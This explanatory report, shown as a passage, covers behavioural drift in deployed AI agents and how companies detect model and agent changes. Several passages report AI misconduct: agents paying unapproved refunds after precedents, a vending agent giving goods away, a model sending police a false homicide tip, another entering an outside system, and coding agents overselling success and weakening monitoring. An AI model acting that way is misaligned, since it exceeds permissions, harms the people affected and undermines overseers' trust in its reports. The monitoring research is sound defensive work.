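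The position of the rule mattered too. Compaction did not weaken rules in the system message, which harnesses normally preserve, but violations rose by 50 points when the same rules were in a user's message and by 45 points when they were loaded from memory. The shop's £200 cap is therefore fairly safe in the system prompt, but a limit that an employee types halfway through a conversation isn't. Restarting doesn't help, because the new session won't contain that limit.

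*ContextEcho* (2026) measured shifts in tone and self-description during long coding sessions. The shift passed the benchmark's 0.30 mark in 17 of 23 models, and compaction (summarising the history) didn't reliably reverse it.

An agent can succeed less often on longer runs even if its behaviour doesn't change, because each extra step is another chance to make an error. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes 8 steps without an error in 85% of runs, and 32 steps in 52%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success fell with the length of the run in nine models, wherever the task was hard enough to cause errors. Much of that fall could come from a constant error rate, so it is weaker evidence of drift than it seems. It is still a good reason to test an agent on runs as long as its real ones.

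### Precedents and saved memories

An agent's correct decision can lead it to violate policy later. Tian, Wang and colleagues (*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, 2026) gave 13 small open-weight models queues of ten requests to delete files, pay refunds or remove software packages. In the refund queues, the seventh request exceeded the approval limit and had no manager's approval. The third was either an ordinary refund or a large one like the seventh, but with a manager's approval. The models were supposed to pay the approved large refund and withhold the unapproved one.

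Across all three kinds of request, every model committed more violations after an approved precedent. Nemotron-3.5 was the worst affected, with violations rising from 5% of runs to 53%. Seed-OSS-36B was the least affected, going from no violations to 4 in 1,536 runs, which could be chance. When Tian and colleagues edited the history so that the agent appeared to have skipped the approved item, it became more likely to skip the forbidden one. All 13 models are small enough to run on a single graphics chip, and most of the tests had reasoning switched off, so the effect may well be weaker in the large models that many companies use.

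Starting a new session removes such a precedent unless the agent has saved it. Tian and colleagues cite work by Liang and colleagues (2026) in which notes saved after harmless sessions turned a one-time permission into a standing rule. At the shop, it would be dangerous for the agent to keep a note such as "refunded £240 without asking, customer was happy".

An agent's saved memories can affect its actions even when they have nothing to do with the task. For *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) wrote 105 workplace tasks that each ended in one tool call. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a handful of memories about the user's private life. In one task, the agent had to check a large product catalogue before a merge, and it had a memory that the user liked to skim novels. The researchers tested whether the agent chose a quick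 check over a comprehensive one.

Every model attempted each task five times under three conditions: no memories, neutral memories, and memories that expressed a trait such as impatience or thrift. The score is the share of critical settings that moved to a worse value than in the run without memories. Scores were 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with memories that expressed a trait.

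These scenarios are deliberate worst cases, since an AI system rewrote each one in up to four attempts to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible. The researchers then swapped memories between scenarios so that the memories no longer shared vocabulary with the tool. The excess over neutral memories fell from 0.74 to 0.63 in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 in GPT-5.4. The experiment is good evidence that irrelevant memories can alter the actions of recent models, but it can't show how often this happens at work, and it didn't follow any agent over time.

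In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) followed agents through 1,200 to 2,400 tasks each, mostly using the older GPT-4o mini. One group of agents kept a fixed set of correct examples, while another stored every task it finished, right or wrong. Compared with keeping the fixed set, storing everything lowered success from 16.9% to 13.0% on questions about health records and from 40.5% to 32.5% in a driving task, and made almost no difference in a third task. The agents tended to copy whichever stored run most resembled the new case, then stored the copy, so errors spread. Agents that stored only correct runs did far better, at 38.9% on the health-record questions and 50.9% in the driving task.

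Notes can also change in meaning as the agent rewrites them. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a woman's plan to build an academy became a saved statement that she was already building it. Such changes increased with each round of rewriting. Similarly, a note that a customer "may qualify" for business terms could become a note that the customer "qualifies".

Deleting a bad note from an agent's memory may not correct its behaviour. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that records of work done under a faulty rule remain, and an agent that draws lessons from them can derive the same rule again. Their data are consistent with this loop but don't prove it. *Layered Mutability* (2026) restored an agent's original prompt but left 50 saved memories in place, and the agent's replies still differed from its original ones nearly as much as they had before the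 prompt was restored. The paper cautions that almost any change in context can alter wording, so its measure may be a poor guide to conduct. The safest reset is probably to restore the whole memory, including the work records, from a copy made before the problem began.

Evidence from real use is thinner. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly talked it into lower prices and free goods. The agent set prices to zero and bought a live fish, and the business went broke. The customers and stock were real, but the effect of the customers' persuasion can't be separated from that of the agent's own history. The paper classes 56 of its 695 entries as accumulated behavioural drift, but a collection of failures can't show how common such drift is among agents in general.

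### The "Agent Drift" simulation

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) has the most quotable figures on drift in business agents, but they all come from a simulation. It covers 847 simulated workflows and reports a median onset of drift after 73 interactions and a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%. Rath modelled teams of agents in business automation, finance and compliance, patterned their behaviour on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and set the correct answers through the simulation's parameters. The paper reports no measurements of deployed agents. Its limitations section mentions data from financial services and observation windows of 18 months, which could suggest real deployments, but the method section makes clear that the workflows and their timeframes are simulated.

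Rath's Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures in four groups:

ASI = 0.30C + 0.25T + 0.25I + 0.20B

C covers the consistency of answers, reasoning and confidence. T covers which tools the agents use, in what order and with what settings. I covers coordination between agents, and B covers reply length, new kinds of error and human corrections. Each letter is the average of three measures, scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. Rath doesn't derive the weights from data.

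The index compares rolling windows of 50 interactions with a baseline of the first 20, which is a very small sample. If an agent refunds 80% of a certain kind of claim, the rate in a sample of 20 can easily be anywhere from 60% to 95%. Early interactions may also involve different work from later ones, and the index would then register that difference as drift. Some of the simulated workflows had only five interactions in total, too few for a baseline.

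The threshold for drift changes from one result to the next.

| Purpose | Index value that counts as drift |
|---|---|
| Median onset at 73 interactions | Below 0.85 |
| Stated rule for detecting drift | Below 0.75 in three windows in a row |
| Classifying types of drift | Below 0.70 for more than 100 interactions |
| Fall in success to 50.6% | Below 0.70, compared with systems above 0.85 |

A simulated system with an index of 0.84 has therefore started to drift by the first definition but isn't in the group with 50.6% success, so the paper doesn't show that success collapses after 73 interactions. The comparison is also partly circular. The index already includes errors and human corrections, so systems with a low index will tend to need more corrections, which Rath then reports as a consequence of drift.

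Rath names group B as the fastest to decline and group C as the most resilient, which looks odd because the paper reports nearly equal declines for the two over 500 interactions (46% for B and 45% for C).

The paper is useful as a list of things to measure, and its suggestion that an agent's outputs feed back into its inputs fits what Xiong and colleagues found with stored runs. But the paper can't support any estimate of how many real agents drift, how soon, or how well a remedy works. Its figure of 81.5% less drift from three combined remedies comes from the same simulation, so it doesn't show how well they would work in real agents. Other researchers still cite the paper. For example, *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) cites it for the claim that biases in memory shift an agent away from its instructions.

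### When approval becomes routine

The people who approve an agent's actions are also a guardrail, and their habits can change while the agent stays the same. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most prompts probably concern safe commands. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

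More users are also granting standing permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

Experienced Claude Code users could instead use automatic approval more often because the agent has earned their trust. Anthropic favours this explanation in its February 2026 study and notes that the same users also interrupt more often. Among its own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People who see an agent improve have good reason to check it less. Selection may also contribute, because users who distrust the agent are less likely to keep using it long enough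 to count as experienced.

Planting an error can help distinguish trust from inattention, since a reviewer with well-founded trust should still stop an obviously dangerous command. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission prompt in each session with such a command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is fairly strong evidence of fatigue within a session. But the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, and the study didn't measure change over months. Anthropic also had a product to promote, and used the results to justify switching from manual approval to an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

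Both readings may be right, because people who review an agent that is nearly always correct get little practice at rejecting its proposals. At the shop, an employee who has approved two hundred sound refunds may not read the next one. The shop will then pay out more of the doubtful refunds above £200, although the agent proposes the same refunds as before. Restarting the agent won't help. If the traces record only the final payments, the change will look like drift in the agent, so the shop needs to record what the agent proposed separately from what the employee approved.

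## How can a company tell that a supplier's model has changed?

A company can't inspect a supplier's model, but it can send the model the same requests at two times and compare the replies. The replies will differ somewhat even if the model hasn't changed, so the company needs a statistical test of whether both sets come from the same distribution.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) frames the problem as a hypothesis test, in a form that later researchers adopted. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x in March, and Q(y | x) the same probability in September. The null hypothesis is that P = Q for every prompt in a chosen set. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model has not changed. The company picks a threshold in advance, such as 0.05, and treats any p-value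 below it as evidence of a change.

### Why identical requests get different replies

Some of the variation is deliberate. A model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the probability of choosing that token is proportional to e^(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. If the only two candidates score 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the server always takes the token with the highest score, so the reply should never vary.

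A model that hasn't changed can still give different answers to the same prompt, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. The main reason, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes from the post, is that the load on the servers keeps changing. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can affect the order in which the server adds numbers, which matters because computers round as they go. For example, a computer that keeps three digits gets 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 100 if it adds from left to right, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Such rounding errors can reverse a close choice between two tokens.

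The article *The Unseen Variable* reports that Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request 1,000 times to an unchanged Qwen3-235B model at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. When the lab used software whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. A company that raises an alarm whenever a reply differs from last month's will therefore get many false alarms.

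### Log-probability tracking

Some suppliers return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the reply. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so 50% becomes −0.69. These numbers contain much more information than the text. If a token's probability drops from 61% to 55%, a few readings can be enough to show it. A company that only counted how often the token appeared would need about a thousand replies from before the drop and another thousand from after it.

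Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on this. They send the one-letter prompt "x" N times in each period and ask for a single token in reply. For each candidate token, they average the log probability over the N requests. The test statistic S is the mean absolute difference between the two periods' averages, taken over all n candidate tokens:

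S = (1/n) × Σ |average in period 1 − average in period 2|

Suppliers return only the top 5 to 20 candidate tokens, so a token may be missing from some replies. When one is missing, the researchers fill in the lowest value from the same reply, since its true value can't be higher.

Here is an invented example with two candidate tokens and four requests in each period.

| Token | March readings | Average | September readings | Average | Difference |
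|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.60, −0.62, −0.59, −0.59 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "It" | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.00, −1.02, −0.99, −0.99 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

S is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15. To find out whether chance could produce a value this large, the company pools the eight replies and recalculates S for each of the 70 ways to split them into two groups of four. Only the original split and the same split with the groups swapped give an S of 0.15 or more, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With more requests there are too many splits to try, so the computer uses a random sample.

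Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models, with changes ranging from a single step of extra training to severe damage. The table gives the detection score, or AUC, which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
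| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap a good deal, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its low price. The $0.14 covers one request an hour at GPT-4.1 rates, so ten readings take ten hours to collect. DailyBench, an earlier project that ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

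Log-probability tracking also reliably detected smaller changes, down to the deletion of one weight in 1,024. The algebra questions reliably detected deletions only from about one weight in 16, and model equality testing only from half the weights. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that alters the model very little. The researchers designed both log-probability tracking and the benchmark, and none of the five models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the scores may not carry over to the much larger models that companies buy.

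### What 189 endpoints showed

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (model services that customers can call) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They could not know when a real change had happened, so they set a strict rule. They compared each endpoint's latest 24 replies with the previous 24 and recorded a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the candidates' probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The rule would have missed many smaller changes.

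It still produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. That is partly because seven of the ten providers mainly serve open-weight models and account for 152 of the 189 endpoints. But those seven also had a higher rate of change, about 1.1 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together. Published weights don't change, but the company that hosts them can compress them, replace the software or send requests to another model.

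None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints triggered the rule, including the pinned version gpt-4o-2024-08-06. For the same version, Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 configuration codes in two months of 2026. The periods don't overlap, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most changes in configuration code have little effect on the model's behaviour.

No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes. The researchers wrote to four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one suspected change was probably trivial. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which suggests a superficial edit to how the software splits text into tokens.

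### Tests that need only the text

Most suppliers don't return log probabilities. In 2025, only 164 (23%) of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, did so. Suppliers can also make one-token monitoring more expensive. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

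Model equality testing works with any text. Gao and colleagues compare replies position by position and count the matches. If the model hasn't changed, a March reply should match a September reply in about as many positions as it matches another March reply. The test statistic is the average number of matches within each period minus the average number between periods, and the p-value again comes from shuffling. The count is crude, because one inserted word shifts every later word. "Please send a photo" and "Please kindly send a photo" match only in the first position. Even so, with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical case of compression or hidden watermarking about three times in four.

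Gao and colleagues used the test to compare 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with the weights Meta published. In summer 2024, 11 of the 31 differed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One provider's version was about as far from the original as a different company's model would have been. To look for change over time, a company would compare the endpoint's current replies with ones it had stored earlier. *DiFR* (2025) describes a related test, but it needs a reference copy of the model on the company's own computers, so it can't be used with closed models.

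*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) reduces each reply to one number, such as its word count, and uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare replies from two periods. For every possible word count, the test calculates the share of replies in each period with at most that many words. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. For example, if 40% of March replies and 55% of September replies have at most 50 words, the gap at 50 words is 15 percentage points.

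Dima and colleagues measured how early the test could detect a new model that had answered only some of the requests. With 11,000 texts in each sample, word count detected a 3% difference in the mixture of two models 97% of the time, but never a 2% difference. Word count worked better than elaborate measures of tone and style. More similar models would be harder to tell apart, and OpenAI retired the older of these two in January 2024.

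The test can also detect hidden instructions. Dima and colleagues added a line to a system prompt telling Llama 3 to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". Individual book reviews looked normal, but across 3,000 of them the average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. A similar line about the "happiest" model also lowered the average, to 0.48, so the test can reveal a change even when its direction makes little sense.

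A company could run this test at almost no cost on replies its agent already sends to customers, but a change in the mix of cases would then also trigger it. The test would miss an agent that starts approving refunds it used to refuse if its messages stay the same length.

### B3IT: looking for close calls

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that uses only text output and comes close to the accuracy of log-probability tracking. It relies on border inputs, prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, even after a slight change to the model. With a border input, rounding errors determine which token is chosen, so both appear when the prompt is repeated. A slight change to the model widens the gap in likelihood between the two tokens,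 and one of them stops appearing.

To find border inputs, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. On most endpoints this takes fewer than 1,500 requests. They then sample each border input 50 times as a baseline. For a later check, they collect three replies to each of five border inputs.

Three replies are so few that, if two tokens are equally likely, all three will show the same token a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³) with no change in the model. The researchers therefore average the difference between old and new proportions over all five prompts. In their field study, they also required the average to stay low for at least four days and then high for at least four.

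Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 rates, with a detection score of 0.9 on a larger set of altered models. The best competing method that used only text scored 0.61 on the same budget. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One has an independent explanation, because the hosting company Together AI recorded in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral 3 14B, in January 2026.

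B3IT doesn't work when the supplier hides the model's reasoning, because the company can't see the first token. The supplier must also let customers set the temperature at or near zero. Border inputs depend on the exact model, so the company may have to find new ones after each change.

### Checking every hour without constant false alarms

A company that tests a model for changes every hour with a p-value threshold of 0.05 should expect about 438 false alarms a year (0.05 × 8,760), even if the model never changes. A stricter threshold reduces the number, but some false alarms remain likely as long as the checks continue.

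E-values let a company check a model repeatedly while limiting the risk of a false alarm. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the model hasn't changed, like the payout from a £1 bet that it has. One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is 1/(2√p), so 0.04 gives 2.5, 0.01 gives 5 and 0.64 gives only 0.63. The company multiplies the e-values together as they arrive, as if it staked all its winnings on each new check. If the model is stable, the product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the company checks, so the company can raise the alarm at 20. Three checks with p-values of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.04 would bring the product to about 31, which is enough to raise the alarm.

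*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that uses e-values. Every few hours, it takes a "fingerprint" of an endpoint by sending 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts. It converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content, then checks whether the new replies differ more from the baseline replies than replies within one fingerprint differ from each other. Shuffling the replies gives a p-value, which the system combines with the earlier evidence. After an alarm, the newest fingerprint becomes the baseline.

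In a controlled test, Stability Monitor detected a new model family, a new version, new serving software and compressed weights at the next fingerprint. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints to detect. Leshin and two of the paper's three other authors work for Project VAIL, which runs the monitor. The paper reports only a handful of trials and doesn't give the threshold or the formula for combining the evidence. The formula matters because simply multiplying the evidence from each check is safe only if each check is fair given the earlier results. Stability Monitor compares every new fingerprint with the same baseline, so an unrepresentative baseline could push all the checks towards a false alarm.

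The methods differ widely in how many requests they need and what they are likely to miss.

| Method | Requests per check, as tested | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 10 | Changes that appear only after the first token |
| Model equality testing | 250 | Small changes to the model |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 3,000 to 22,000 | Changes that don't affect the chosen feature |
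| B3IT | 15 | Changes that appear only after the first token |
| Behavioural fingerprints | 800 | Changes on subjects outside the fixed prompts |

*KBF* (2026) points out that log-probability tracking, B3IT and Stability Monitor all depend on a stable history of the same endpoint. Resellers that pass requests on to other providers often switch between them, so a company that buys through a reseller may never get a usable baseline.

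### Measuring conduct directly

These tests all check for differences of any kind. In October 2026, Kaplan published an instrument that measures whether a model's behaviour has become worse. The work described earlier on reasoning and harmful medical advice was a trial of this instrument.

The test has three sets of prompts. The first has 30 questions about whether the model seeks more resources or access than its task needs, and the second has 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these questions is asked in six wordings. The third set has 35 clearly harmful requests that the model should refuse. A second language model labels every answer as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers. Errors that the labelling model makes equally often before and after a change cancel out, so the labels don't have to be perfect.

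Kaplan also calculated the smallest change the instrument can detect, which most studies of drift don't do. Each model answered every question twice, and the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the resources questions although nothing had changed. The smallest drift the instrument would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, which is about 3 to 11 points for the first two sets of questions and 11 to 23 for the harmful requests. The instrument is most precise for a model that nearly always gives the aligned answer, because such a model's answers vary least. A tester needs four times as many questions to halve the smallest detectable drift. A better labelling model would barely help, because most of the noise comes from the model under test.

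A company using such a test on a supplier's model would face two further problems. Kaplan found that the same model's results differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, and customers don't choose which server handles their requests. An overall average can also hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. In a preliminary run across seven kinds, a harmful fine-tune lowered the overall score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but lowered the score on seeking resources by about 18. Kaplan tested two small open models in chat format, but no closed models or suppliers' updates, so the test's precision for business agents is unknown.

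### After an alarm

An alarm from any test that looks for a difference may have a harmless cause. In December 2025 Stability Monitor reported a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. A month earlier, almost every fingerprint of the Kimi K2 model at another host, DeepInfra, had triggered an alarm, while the developer's own service triggered none. A company using a host like DeepInfra would learn that the service is unstable but couldn't tell which changes were important.

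The size of a statistical difference is also a poor guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared programming accuracy across versions of the Llama models, the statistical distance between two versions' replies explained only 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. Some pairs gave very different replies because they failed in different ways.

A monitor can also miss a change in the agent's behaviour. One that sends "x" straight to the model bypasses the harness, so it would have found nothing during the Claude Code problems of spring 2026. A new safety filter that blocks certain refund requests would probably let "x" through, so the monitor would miss that too. Faults that affect only some requests are also harder to detect. Chauvin and colleagues' B3IT paper cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and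 went undetected for weeks. A daily average of log probabilities would show only about a sixth of the shift that such a fault causes in each affected reply.

A supplier could also hide a change by recognising the test prompts and keeping its answers to them the same. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that no test based on prompts can rule this out. They propose that suppliers run models in secure hardware that signs each reply together with a record of the exact configuration. This would reveal every change, including harmless ones, but it requires the supplier's cooperation, as well as infrastructure that doesn't yet exist for commercial AI services.

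Chauvin and colleagues recommend log-probability tracking as a cheap first check that prompts a closer investigation. The online shop would then run a fixed set of refund cases through the whole agent, because a shift in the probabilities after "x" can't show whether the agent now pays out £250 without asking an employee.

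## How can a company tell that its own agent is acting differently?

Tests of a supplier's endpoint can show that a model has changed, but a company also needs to know whether its agent now handles customers' cases differently. To find out, it has to record what the agent does, group similar cases and compare their outcomes with a baseline. The statistics are fairly simple, but having the records is harder because the company must start collecting the baseline before anyone suspects drift.

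### Why drift goes unnoticed

A refund agent that has started to accept weak claims doesn't produce an error message the way broken software usually does. The order lookup still works, the payment goes through and the customer gets a polite reply, so a dashboard of response times and failed requests looks the same as before.

The company may also learn late, or never, whether the agent handled a case correctly. A customer whose valid claim was refused might complain, or might shop elsewhere. A customer who got an undeserved refund has no reason to mention it. The evidence is spread across several systems, with the conversation in the agent product, the payment in the accounts and the employee's approval in a ticketing tool, and these records may not share a case number.

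Rao, Keller and colleagues collected practitioners' accounts of such problems for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), in March 2026. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 for federal staff, members of NIST's AI Consortium and invited outside experts. They reported total attendance of over 250, but their counts for the three workshops add up to 216. They also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the statements from the workshops and papers into themes.

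Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted thresholds for how large a deviation should trigger a review. Rao and colleagues list drift as hard to detect, and cite research finding that correct labels for live cases are often delayed, costly or unavailable. They also describe logs fragmented across distributed systems. How often to check and how to divide the work between people and automated graders remained open questions. This is good evidence of what experts find difficult, but it doesn't measure how many agents drift or how long drift lasts, and the literature search ended in June 2025.

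A single harmful action can go unnoticed for weeks in the same way. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model had been told to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The form worked as designed, so the submission caused no error to investigate.

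Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, though by Fortune's dates nearly twelve weeks passed between the tip and the notification. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Nothing suggests the model had changed, so the case isn't an example of drift. But if a plainly false police report can go undetected for that long at an AI company, a slightly higher refund rate at a shop could go unnoticed for much longer.

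Anthropic took even longer to find an incident from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into a real outside system during a security test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The second scan was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. The first had missed the set because nobody had a complete list of the transcripts that mattered.

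### What a trace has to contain

A trace is useful for later comparison if someone can tell from it which version of each part was running and what it did. For the refund agent, that means recording roughly the following.

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Name requested, name and any configuration code returned, temperature, reasoning effort |
| Harness | Version number, and any point at which it shortened the history |
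| Instructions | Version of the system prompt |
| Documents and memory | Each passage or note the harness added, with its version |
| Tools | Version of each tool description, and every call with its inputs and result |
| Guardrails | Version of each check, its decision and the permissions in force |
| People | What the agent proposed, and what the reviewer decided |
| Outcome | Refund, refusal, escalation or question, plus any later complaint or reversal |

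To save space, the harness can store a hash of the prompt in each trace instead of the full text. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if even one character does. Different hashes show that two prompts differed but not how, so the company also has to keep a copy of each prompt it has used. The same applies to help pages and tool descriptions.

Version records matter most when several things change at once. Suppose refunds on disputed claims rise in the same week that the shop edits its prompt and the supplier updates the model. If the shop has recorded which versions it used and the old model is still available, it can run the same cases with all four combinations of old and new prompt and model. If refunds are higher with the new prompt on both models, the prompt is the likely cause.

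OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software monitoring data, covers part of this list. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans, each a record of one operation, for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to the model. Both documents have "Development" status in 2026 copies, so field names may still change. Software built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old format by default, so two teams that both follow OpenTelemetry may produce records in different formats.

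TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that the OpenTelemetry conventions identify an agent by name, ID and, since version 1.40, version number, but don't cover who authorised it to act or under what limits. An agent's version number is useful only if it changes whenever any part of the agent does. If a team updates the number for new code but not for an edited help page that the agent uses, two different agents will have the same version number.

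According to OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, recording the text of prompts and replies is optional. Leaving it out protects customers' privacy and saves storage. But a team that keeps only token counts and response times can't later tell whether the agent refused a valid claim. A reasonable compromise is to record outcomes and versions for every run, and to keep the full text of a random sample with personal details removed.

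### Replay sets

A replay set is a fixed collection of test cases that the company reruns after every change and at regular intervals. The regular runs are meant to catch a supplier's unannounced changes. Because the cases stay the same, a difference in the results can't come from a shift in customers' requests.

The shop could build its test set from old traces with the personal details removed. The set would include routine claims, disputed ones, amounts just below and above the £200 cap, and cases the agent once got wrong. Some test cases should be as long as real conversations, because agents follow rules less reliably as a conversation gets longer. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had no such benchmark.

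Each test case needs its own controlled environment. If a customer made a claim on day 12 of a 30-day limit, the test has to keep the date fixed, or the claim will eventually fall outside the limit and the agent will rightly refuse it. The tools should use a test database, so that the agent can look up orders in any sequence and no real money moves. Bot Mutiny reports that, after the Philadelphia tip and similar cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

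A company can't test the effect of anything it freezes. If a shop's replay set always supplies the March returns page, for example, the test will reveal a change in the model but not the effect of a new returns page. The shop therefore needs two runs, one with frozen documents and memory and one with the current versions. If only the second run shows a difference, the cause is probably in the documents or memory.

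A fixed replay set also goes out of date as customers bring new kinds of problem. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends testing every update against both a permanent set and a fresh set of cases that differ from the old ones. The paper is a proposal with no measurements, but the reasoning is sound. A team that keeps correcting its prompt until the replay set passes may improve results only on those cases.

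### Sampled live traffic

The other method is to grade a random sample of real runs. The sample includes requests that nobody thought to put in the replay set, along with customers' long conversations and the agent's current memory. Its weakness is that the cases differ from month to month and come without reference answers.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used this method on about 8,600 real coding sessions. About 5,000 came from a public dataset, SWE-chat, and the rest from Zhang's organisation, Transluce, which makes software for analysing agents' behaviour. The study looked for two kinds of misconduct: overselling success, such as declaring that all the tests had been converted after deleting one, and weakening review or monitoring without the user's permission.

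In the public dataset, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9% severe evasion of monitoring. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. The two groups differed in users, tasks and models, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these. It suggests that a company shouldn't take its baseline from someone else's traffic. Zhang also warns against comparing models within the data, because each handled a different, non-random set of sessions. The same problem arises if a company tries a new model on easy claims first and then compares the results with the old model's.

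A company may want to oversample rare but costly cases. The shop could grade every refund above £150 and one in fifty of the others. To estimate the overall violation rate, it would have to count each graded smaller refund fifty times, or the large refunds would have too much weight in the result.

### Counting changed outcomes

For two versions of an agent, t and t+1, Abbas and colleagues define the share of cases whose outcome differs:

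D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_t+1(x)]

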